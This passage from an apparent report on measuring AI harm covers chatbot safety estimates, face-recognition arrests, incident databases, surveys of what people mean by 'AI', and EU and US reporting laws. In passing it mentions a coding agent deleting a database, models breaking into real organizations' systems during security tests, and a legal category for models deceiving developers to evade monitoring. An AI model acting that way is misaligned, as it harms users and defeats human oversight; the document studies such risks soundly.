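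The 60% and 8% figures are probably far too high for ordinary conversations. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 could therefore be much too large.

The trend is more credible than the totals because OpenAI also estimates that, in real use, recent safeguards and a newer model reduced inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But this is the company's assessment of its own product, and clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found a smaller reduction of 52%. Both figures are below the 87% reduction implied by the assumed fall from 60% to 8%.

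Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share with undesired responses, then divided harm by exposure. The number of conversations cancels out, leaving only OpenAI's error rates. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's test results, applied to the whole industry. Better data on the number of users would change the estimate of total harm but barely affect the harm rate.

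OpenAI's share of chatbot web traffic was falling during this period, to about 60%. Suppose its rivals had not improved at all and had 40% of the conversations throughout 2025. The overall share of harmful conversations would then have been:

0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60% ≈ 44%

This is still below 60%, so the average probably fell unless other chatbots got worse or started out much safer. But pooling all chatbots could conceal a lack of improvement, or even a rising harm rate, among the users most at risk. Companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users, and most of the widely reported suicides in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers.

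The 59% probability also depends on rough judgments about uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues used an uncertainty factor of 2 for each harm estimate. With a factor of 5, which seems reasonable given the test conversations, their formula gives about 26% for "mitigating" and 62% for "unclassifiable".

### Wrongful arrests and deliberate attacks

Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate the number of wrongful arrests or how often police use face recognition. The ACLU documented two US cases a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database had six matching records for each of 2022 and 2024, but the 2024 records describe between 15 and 71 arrests. These figures don't cover 2025, the second year in the question.

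There is no national count of searches by state and local police. The best substitute was a 2020 sample in which 54 of 268 cities used the technology. Extending the earlier trend gives about 25% of jurisdictions in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 32% in 2025, but the range for 2025 is 25% to 56%. These percentages give a city that runs one search a year the same weight as a city that runs thousands.

The choice between these measures could reverse the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues mention one company whose police searches doubled in about a year, while the estimated share of jurisdictions grew by about 8%. If wrongful arrests had risen by 50% over the same period, the rate per search would have fallen but the rate per jurisdiction would have risen. Leaving the case unclassified was right because the count of police searches needed to classify it is missing.

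The framework has the same difficulty with deliberate attacks. Criminals don't report how many people they try to deceive, and failed attempts often leave no record. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, the AI Incident Database had 21 matching records, but the estimated number of victims ranged from 23 to 970,166 because some records cover whole waves of fraud. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Attempted scams may have grown faster than complaints, in which case each attempt became less likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues consider this more likely than not, but found the evidence too weak to classify the trend.

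### The limits of splitting by type

Counting incidents separately for each type of system removes the effect of differences in the mix of types. It doesn't show how much each type was used or how likely its incidents were to be recorded. Even if a database correctly labeled every agent incident it contained, it would not show how many tasks agents carried out or how many failures their owners kept private.

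To test how well news-based records track one type of system, Abraham and colleagues compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these vehicles. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded up to 4 incidents a month and the state up to 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

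Part of the mismatch may come from differences in scope, since the database appears to include incidents involving Teslas that needed a human driver and some vehicles outside California. Even so, the mismatch is a serious reason for caution about using news-based counts to follow trends in other types of system, where there are no official reports to check them against.

The same study shows how exposure data can change an apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database's count of autonomous-vehicle incidents was roughly flat, while the number of incidents per million miles in California appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could easily be due to chance.

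A poor measure of exposure can also create false confidence. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks may show how much interest the tools attract, but they don't measure how many videos each user makes, which can range from none to thousands. They accept that their results describe how reporting changed relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per deepfake.

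Systems of the same type can still be very different. If Waymo accounted for 49% of driverless miles and 68% of crash reports, it reported about twice as many crashes per mile as the rest of the industry combined. Other companies may drive on easier roads or detect fewer minor collisions, so Waymo's cars aren't necessarily less safe. Even so, the industry's crash rate could change simply because Waymo grew faster or slower than its rivals.

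Dividing the records further, by company, model or setting, leaves fewer incidents in each group, so chance has a larger relative effect on each count. If incidents happen independently, a count of n typically varies by about √n and falls within about 2√n of its average 95% of the time. The table applies this to the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025, divided into equal groups for simplicity.

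| Division | Incidents per group | Chance variation (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 362 | ± 10% |
| 6 system types | About 60 | ± 25% |
| 6 system types in 10 industries | About 6 | ± 80% |

When a group has very few incidents, even a doubling is weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. If six incidents occur over two years and the rate stays the same, chance alone would produce an increase at least as large as two to four about a third of the time. Mengesha and colleagues' software does not report a trend from database records if either period has fewer than three full matches.

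Separating groups makes the most sense when their harm rates probably differ a lot and someone can measure their exposure. Driverless cars and chatbots easily meet the first condition, and driverless cars nearly meet the second. For smaller differences, statisticians often use partial pooling, which moves each small group's estimate toward the average of similar groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer cases. This could work well for two brands of coding agent, but it would be a poor way to estimate a coding agent's risk from face recognition data, because there is little reason to expect the two harm rates to be similar.

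## What do surveys measure when they ask about "AI"?

Surveys can supply some of what incident databases lack. Opinion polls show how worried people are about AI, and usage surveys often serve as a rough measure of exposure. But many ask only about "AI", so people answer about whatever system they have in mind.

### What people have in mind

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 5,119 adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* lists every kind of answer that at least 3% gave.

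| First thing that comes to mind | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

Chatbots were by far the most common answer, but most people didn't name them. Face recognition, credit scoring and social media feeds don't appear in the table. If two people tell a pollster that AI worries them, one could be thinking of ChatGPT and the other of *The Terminator*. Someone who thinks of chatbots first may still consider other systems when answering a longer question, so the table is only a rough guide to what people have in mind.

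People's ideas of AI also change over time. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked almost 13,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They used a language model to estimate how human-like each metaphor was, by checking whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". This test counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like, but not "AI is a library".

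Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. The growing use of chatbots is a plausible reason, since chatbots, unlike spam filters, talk like people. The metaphors and their tone together explained about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. The link could run in either direction, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons.

Some pollsters try to solve the problem by defining AI at the start of the survey. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) defined it for 1,330 Americans as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans". In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) used a longer definition that mentions finding patterns in large amounts of data and generating text, images or music. The first definition probably makes people think of robots and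 chatbots, while the second more easily covers loan-scoring software, so the choice of definition can affect the answers.

### Experiments on wording

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of whether the word itself matters. It reports two experiments with online volunteers, most of them in the UK. In the first, 397 people were each randomly assigned one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and asked what the thing was like.

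The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed to people, 18% in how capable it seemed, 14% in how human-like and 11% in how complex. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. But when the same people judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, the term made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

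In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris to maintain a machine. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of customer calls. The researchers again varied the term for the system, and some participants read about a human manager instead. The table shows the range of average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

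| What the system did | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned work | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |
| Evaluated work | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |

When the system evaluated Chris, changing the term could move the fairness rating by about one point. Changing the task had a larger effect. The lowest fairness rating for assigning work was 1.5 points above the highest for evaluating it. No term consistently got the best ratings. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating work and the worst for assigning it.

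Wording can also affect whether a study seems to confirm earlier research. In an experiment by Lee, people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with the terms "computer program" and "robot", but found significantly lower trust with "artificial intelligence" and three other terms. One of those three was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording can't be the only reason the results differ.

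*Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar experiment on anxiety, with 552 participants. People felt more positive about "computers" than about "robots" or "new technologies".

Both experiments predate the mass use of chatbots, so their rankings of terms may be out of date. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. The finding that the task matters more than the term is more likely to still hold, because newer surveys also find large differences between uses of AI.

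### One general question and eight specific ones

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports the latest results, from June 2026. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
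|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Almost all of the overall increase happened between 2022 and 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. People may have become more worried about the systems they already knew, or they may have started thinking about a new system. We can't tell which from their answers, and Pew didn't ask what people had in mind until 2026.

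Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. These changes largely canceled out, so the overall figure has barely moved.

In November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, both UK research organizations, instead asked 3,513 UK residents about eight named uses of AI. The table shows six of those uses.

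| Use | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

The share of people who saw a benefit ranges from 36% to 91%, so no single figure for "AI" could represent both ends. People can also see both benefits and dangers in the same system. For example, 91% saw police face recognition as beneficial, but 54% worried that it would lead to false accusations. Pew's question makes such mixed views hard to express.

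Answers vary even among systems of the same type. Almost twice as many people saw a benefit in police face recognition as in welfare assessment, though both use classifiers. Opinions about general-purpose and mental health chatbots differ by 27 points, though both may run on the same language model. The public seems to judge AI mainly by its purpose, so a pollster needs to name the use as well as the technology.

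Population averages also hide which groups worry about which systems. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 39% of the public. But 80% of Black respondents saw general-purpose chatbots as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. A general question about AI would combine these opposite differences into one number. Only 198 respondents were Black, so the margin of error for the 57% is at least 7 points, but the 18-point gap in concern about face recognition is too large to be due to chance alone.

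None of these figures measures how dangerous a system is. Only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses welfare claims, although such a system helped bring down the Dutch government. People had mostly heard of the uses the media cover, such as driverless cars.

### AI that people don't notice

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an investor in AI, tested whether Americans know when they are using AI. Semafor reports that they asked 4,000 adults whether they had used any AI-enabled products in the past week. Separately, they asked about specific products, including Siri, Google Maps, Instagram and Netflix. Of those surveyed, 99% had used at least one of the products, but 64% didn't realize that they had used AI. In its announcement of the results, Gallup (2025) described these people as "unaware".

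Most people recognized that voice assistants use AI, but fewer recognized it in maps, weather apps and streaming services. Someone who doesn't think of Netflix or Instagram as AI probably isn't thinking about recommender systems when a pollster asks about the dangers of AI.

"Unaware" may be too strong. Some people surely know that software chooses which films Netflix shows them but wouldn't call that software AI. Counting a weather app as AI requires a broad definition, and an AI investor may like the idea that almost everyone already uses AI. The gap between 99% and 36% partly reflects a disagreement about what "AI" means.

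Answers also vary widely when surveys ask about particular products. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, 49% said they use chatbots and 35% said they have a smart speaker (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Another 10% weren't sure whether they read the summaries. In the same survey, 66% said they interact with "AI" at least several times a week. Depending on the question, survey estimates of the share of the US population that uses AI range from about a third to nearly all.

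### How much AI do businesses use?

Surveys of workplaces vary just as much. The table compares several US figures from the winter of 2025–26.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | 13% |
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firms use AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
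| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firms use any AI | 78% |

The Gallup figures come from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and the 32% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from a comparison in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

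Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. Counting every firm equally therefore gives a much lower figure for AI use than weighting firms by their number of employees. Who answers also matters, since the Survey of Business Uncertainty questions senior executives, who may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

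Whether a survey finds that most workers use AI also depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. Gallup found that by August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily.

A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in behavior. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes a jump in the share of firms reporting AI use, from about 10% to 17%, to the new question. Under the new wording, the share stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees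 Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The old question had already misled people. Several early papers treated the low Census figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, and tried to explain why workers were so far ahead of their employers in using it. The St. Louis Fed economists now think most of this gap was not real.

The same jump could distort a risk estimate. Suppose a researcher divides the number of AI incidents at US businesses by the share of firms that use AI. If the number of incidents stays the same while the measured share rises from 10% to 17%, the apparent harm rate falls by 41%:

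1 − 10/17 ≈ 0.41

The new wording would make the harm rate appear to fall even though nothing had become safer. Comparisons between industries would also be wrong, because the new wording raised measured AI use more in some than in others. Allen reports increases of 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. If the number of incidents stayed constant, the apparent harm rate would fall by 61% in manufacturing but only 32% in professional services, so factories would seem to have made much more progress on safety.

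The new question probably still misses some AI use. The main European survey asks firms about each of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition. Based on the pattern in Europe, the St. Louis Fed economists predicted that about 34% of US firms would report using AI for some purpose, twice the share that did when asked the new question. They think the European list may be one reason for the difference, and the Census Bureau has also found more AI use when it asked extra questions with longer lists. Like people who don't think of Netflix as AI, some managers may not think of their phone system's speech recognition unless a survey lists it.

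Even a perfectly worded survey of this kind would have the same weakness as the count of cities that use face recognition. It would count users without recording how much they use the technology or what they use it for. A firm that drafts one email a week with a chatbot would count the same as a firm of similar size whose agents make thousands of changes a day to customer records.

### When a general question is useful

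The Ada Lovelace Institute designed its survey as an alternative to general questions, but the results include some of the best evidence for using them. Six of the eight AI uses it covered had also appeared in a survey two years earlier, and concern rose for all six, including from 44% to 59% for welfare assessments. If opinions about very different systems rise and fall together, one general question can track the public mood at far lower cost. The institute warns that the comparison is only indicative because the two surveys had different samples.

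A list of specific uses can include only so many and can go out of date. The institute's first survey covered 17 uses, according to *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation by Modhvadia, one of its researchers. The second could include only eight, and two of those, general-purpose chatbots and mental health chatbots, were new. A list written in 2022 would have missed general-purpose chatbots, the technology that most changed public opinion over the next two years. Pew's general question needed no revision, and it registered the jump in concern as soon as it happened.

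General questions also suit decisions about AI as a whole. In a UK survey by the polling organization NatCen, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. People across the political spectrum held this view. Concern about AI rose over the same period, which is consistent with general worry predicting support for regulation, but two surveys are too few to establish this. A government deciding whether to have an AI law at all could reasonably rely on such figures, but they would be a bad guide to what the law should contain. Police face recognition was the most popular of the eight uses, so general worry about AI is not good evidence that voters want it banned.

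A general trend is easiest to interpret when the wording stays the same and people keep thinking of roughly the same systems. Pew has kept its wording the same, but people almost certainly began thinking of different systems around 2023. Pew could check for such shifts in future by asking people every year what they have in mind, and by reporting concern separately for those who think of chatbots and those who think of robots.

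Polls also can't confirm that AI is becoming more dangerous. Concern and incident counts have both risen since 2022, but news coverage can raise both, so they aren't independent signs of growing risk.

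## How do laws define AI, and which incidents must be reported?

Unlike a poll, a law has to define "AI" so that companies know whether the law applies to them. The main legal definitions are about as broad as the everyday word, but the duty to report incidents covers far fewer systems.

### The EU definition, element by element

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. Four invented systems show how these work:

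- a credit model that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay
- a video feed that shows people what they are most likely to keep watching
- a language agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds
- a spreadsheet rule, written by a bank manager, that rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income

| Element | Credit model | Video feed | Language agent | Spreadsheet rule |
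|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| May adapt during use (optional) | Usually not | Often | Usually not | No |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Predict repayment | Maximize viewing | Handle the request | Apply the debt limit |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Prediction | Recommendations | Content and decisions | Decision |
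| Can influence its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inference is the only part of the definition that the spreadsheet rule clearly fails. A system infers if it learns from data how to produce its outputs or reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't infer. The definition depends on how the software works, not on its effect on people, so the credit model and the spreadsheet can be classified differently even when both reject the same applicant for the same loan.

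The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. A system qualifies if it can produce an output that no human exactly specified, even if a person types in all the inputs. Adaptiveness is optional, because under the Act a system "may" have it. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as properties that AI systems have to varying degrees. The different wording should rarely matter, since the Commission treats the ability to infer as the main source of autonomy.

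A system that runs on human-written rules can still meet the definition of AI. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI because they combined doctors' rules to draw conclusions about a patient. A bank's single spreadsheet rule is clearly outside the definition, but a bank system with 500 interacting rules may meet it, and the guidelines don't specify at what point a rule-based system becomes AI.

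### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude some simple software, including programs that sort or filter data, chess programs that score positions with a fixed formula, and forecasts that average past values. A feed that shows the newest posts first probably counts as sorting, so X's chronological feed would fall outside the definition, unlike its algorithmic feed. The guidelines also exclude some machine learning, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation by approximating how clouds behave.

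Credit scoring shows how unclear the boundary is. Lenders have long calculated credit scores with logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The guidelines mention this method in a passage about software that falls outside the definition, but that passage concerns tools for mathematical optimization, and a credit-scoring model isn't obviously one. Fraud detection software trained on labeled transactions is AI under the guidelines, and a credit model learns in much the same way. A bank that scores credit with logistic regression therefore can't be sure whether it uses AI, even though credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use under the Act.

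In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objects to another exclusion in the Commission's guidelines. It covers systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Read literally, this would exempt a hiring tool whose predictions are so poor that a simple average does just as well. The Commission's examples are all basic benchmarks, so it probably didn't intend this result. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

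### The US definition and "Super Intelligence"

Other US federal rules often borrow the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". These systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models through automated analysis, and use the models to suggest information or actions.

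The credit model and the video feed fit this definition easily. The spreadsheet rule doesn't, because it doesn't use automated analysis to build a model. The language agent fits because it makes decisions. Image generators fit less naturally because the US list of outputs omits "content". They can probably still qualify because, as the European Commission notes, generated content is technically a long series of predictions.

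The US definition has no explicit exclusion for simple statistics. A logistic regression scorecard could therefore count as AI in the United States but not in the EU. If so, a count of AI incidents based on legal definitions would include the scorecard's failures only in the United States.

On September 29, 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order didn't change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*. No company gains or loses a legal duty because of the new term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical or future systems that far exceed human abilities, but in federal usage the word now also covers a bank's credit model. People rate the same system differently under different names, so if a federal survey adopted the new term, its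 results would be hard to compare with earlier ones.

### One definition, different rules

A law can define AI broadly and still treat systems differently. According to the Commission's guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosure that some other systems are AI. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

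Whether the AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends mainly on how the system is used. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current text, including changes from July 2026. The list of high-risk uses includes remote face recognition, hiring, decisions on welfare benefits and credit scoring, but exempts software that detects financial fraud. If a bank trained a credit model and a fraud detector on data about the same customers, only the credit model would be high-risk.

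Under the AI Act, the invented language agent isn't high-risk when it answers customers' emails, but it would be if its maker sold it for screening job applicants. An ordinary video feed isn't high-risk either. Self-driving cars fall under vehicle legislation, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly.

A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers feeds on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks from their recommender systems, and take steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A yearly assessment suits gradual harms better than an incident report does, because nobody has to identify a victim or a date. But the platform writes the assessment itself, and the law wouldn't have helped the Turkish news outlets, whose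 readers are mostly outside the EU.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into these platforms. This brings the two laws closer together by letting one body oversee both the feed and any chatbot on the same service, but it doesn't make either system high-risk.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

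The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't have to be reported. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or the organization using the system learns of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

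The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might destroy evidence of the cause. This rule is useful for incident learning because much of the evidence about chatbots and agents is private or short-lived.

The requirement for a causal link makes some harms much easier to report than others. If police in the EU arrested someone after a false face match, the software's provider could trace the arrest to a particular search. But if a credit model were slightly unfair to one group, its provider might never look for the pattern that would trigger a report.

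Reports of credit-scoring incidents are also split between two systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial companies already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. They must file an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. A faulty update that caused both an outage and unfair loan refusals could therefore be recorded in two places.

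### When the EU duties apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national oversight bodies weren't ready. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys.

The amended Act doesn't list Article 73, which covers incident reporting, among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that hardly anyone has to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The Commission could settle the question in its guidance, but it missed its August 2025 deadline and hasn't yet published a final version, according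 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The amendment didn't delay this duty, according to the National Law Review. The Commission issued a separate form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. For now, the EU's working system for AI incident reports therefore covers the models behind leading chatbots and agents, but not the classifiers used to decide who gets a loan.

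The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test of an unreleased model falls under this exception if the test reaches the real internet by mistake. This could matter for cases like the security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems.

### Frontier models in California and New York

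California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
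- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to prompt this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The fourth kind of incident is unusual because it must be reported even if nobody was harmed, so California's narrow law covers something that the EU's broader one does not.

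New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version covered only incidents linked to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The broader definition lets the state learn about some failures before a disaster, and because the two states share it, they can compare their reports.

Both laws apply to only a few companies, and even those companies don't have to report most incidents. Replit's database deletion would not have to be reported, whichever company had made the underlying model, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably wouldn't have to be reported either, unless the models had deceived Anthropic to get around its controls.

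| Rules | What they catch | What they miss | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Classifiers for uses such as police face recognition and credit scoring; agents sold for a listed use | Most feeds, image generators, chatbots and coding agents; self-driving cars | National authorities and the Commission |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models, including those behind many chatbots and agents | Credit models, face matching, feeds and less capable models | The AI Office |
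| Digital Services Act | Feeds and search on the largest platforms | Smaller platforms and AI outside platforms | The Commission and the public, but as risk assessments rather than incident reports |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm and certain security or control failures in frontier models | All other systems, and ordinary harm from frontier models | State authorities |
| US crash reporting order | Driving automation | Everything else | The road safety regulator, which publishes the data |

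Driving automation is the only type of AI with a mandatory, public record of individual incidents, so it has the best estimates of harm rates. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026. They also note that the EU's reports go to different bodies, with no requirement to combine or publish them. However, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so officials there could compare a failed classifier with a failed agent. Outside researchers probably couldn't make such comparisons, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports.

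The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. Authorities can act on such a pattern, but a small company building a similar product may not hear about it, which limits what the reports can achieve.

### What companies tell investors

US securities filings are one of the few mandatory public sources on AI risk. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The law doesn't limit this requirement to particular types of AI system, so in principle the filings could cover them all.

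Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to label the AI risks in them with 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. They labeled incidents with the same types. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

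A company had disclosed the risk type for 50% of the incidents overall, including 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation.

The gap may exist because a system failure can lead to lawsuits or lost customers, while nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. Allmendinger and colleagues favor this explanation, but they had no data on what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that companies also left out some risks that mattered to investors. A missing risk type isn't evidence that a company broke the law.

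Even the 50% is generous, because a disclosure had to match only the type of risk, not the type of system. Two language models checked the matches by comparing the relevant passages with 94 incidents that counted as disclosed both before and after they happened. Each model found that 89 of the passages described the harm that had occurred. But the main model classified 43 of those 89 as either general sentences about the company's AI as a whole or descriptions of a different system. The second model counted 38. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up, although the statement applies equally well to a spam filter.

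Most of the 43 general matches involved Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft, which use many types of AI. Tesla accounted for 26 of the main model's 46 specific matches because its filings describe crashes that happened with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. Being specific is easier with one well-known product than with dozens, and crashes lead to lawsuits. Still, Tesla's filings show that a company can name the system and the harm together, which is much more informative for an investor than a warning about "AI".

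The timing also suggests that companies respond to AI in general. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, and disclosures of many unrelated types of risk spread at about the same time. Only 6% of new disclosures came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. The release of ChatGPT may have prompted companies to write about AI risks that their older systems had posed for years.

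The same filings would appear to disclose far more of the harms if risks were sorted into broader categories. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 risk types with seven wider groups, the share of social system harms with no matching disclosure fell from 98% to 58%. When any mention of an AI harm counted as a match, it fell to 33%. With the wider groups, a warning about a chatbot's mistakes could count as disclosure of harm to the news media, even though the two problems need very different remedies.

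### Broad terms or specific ones?

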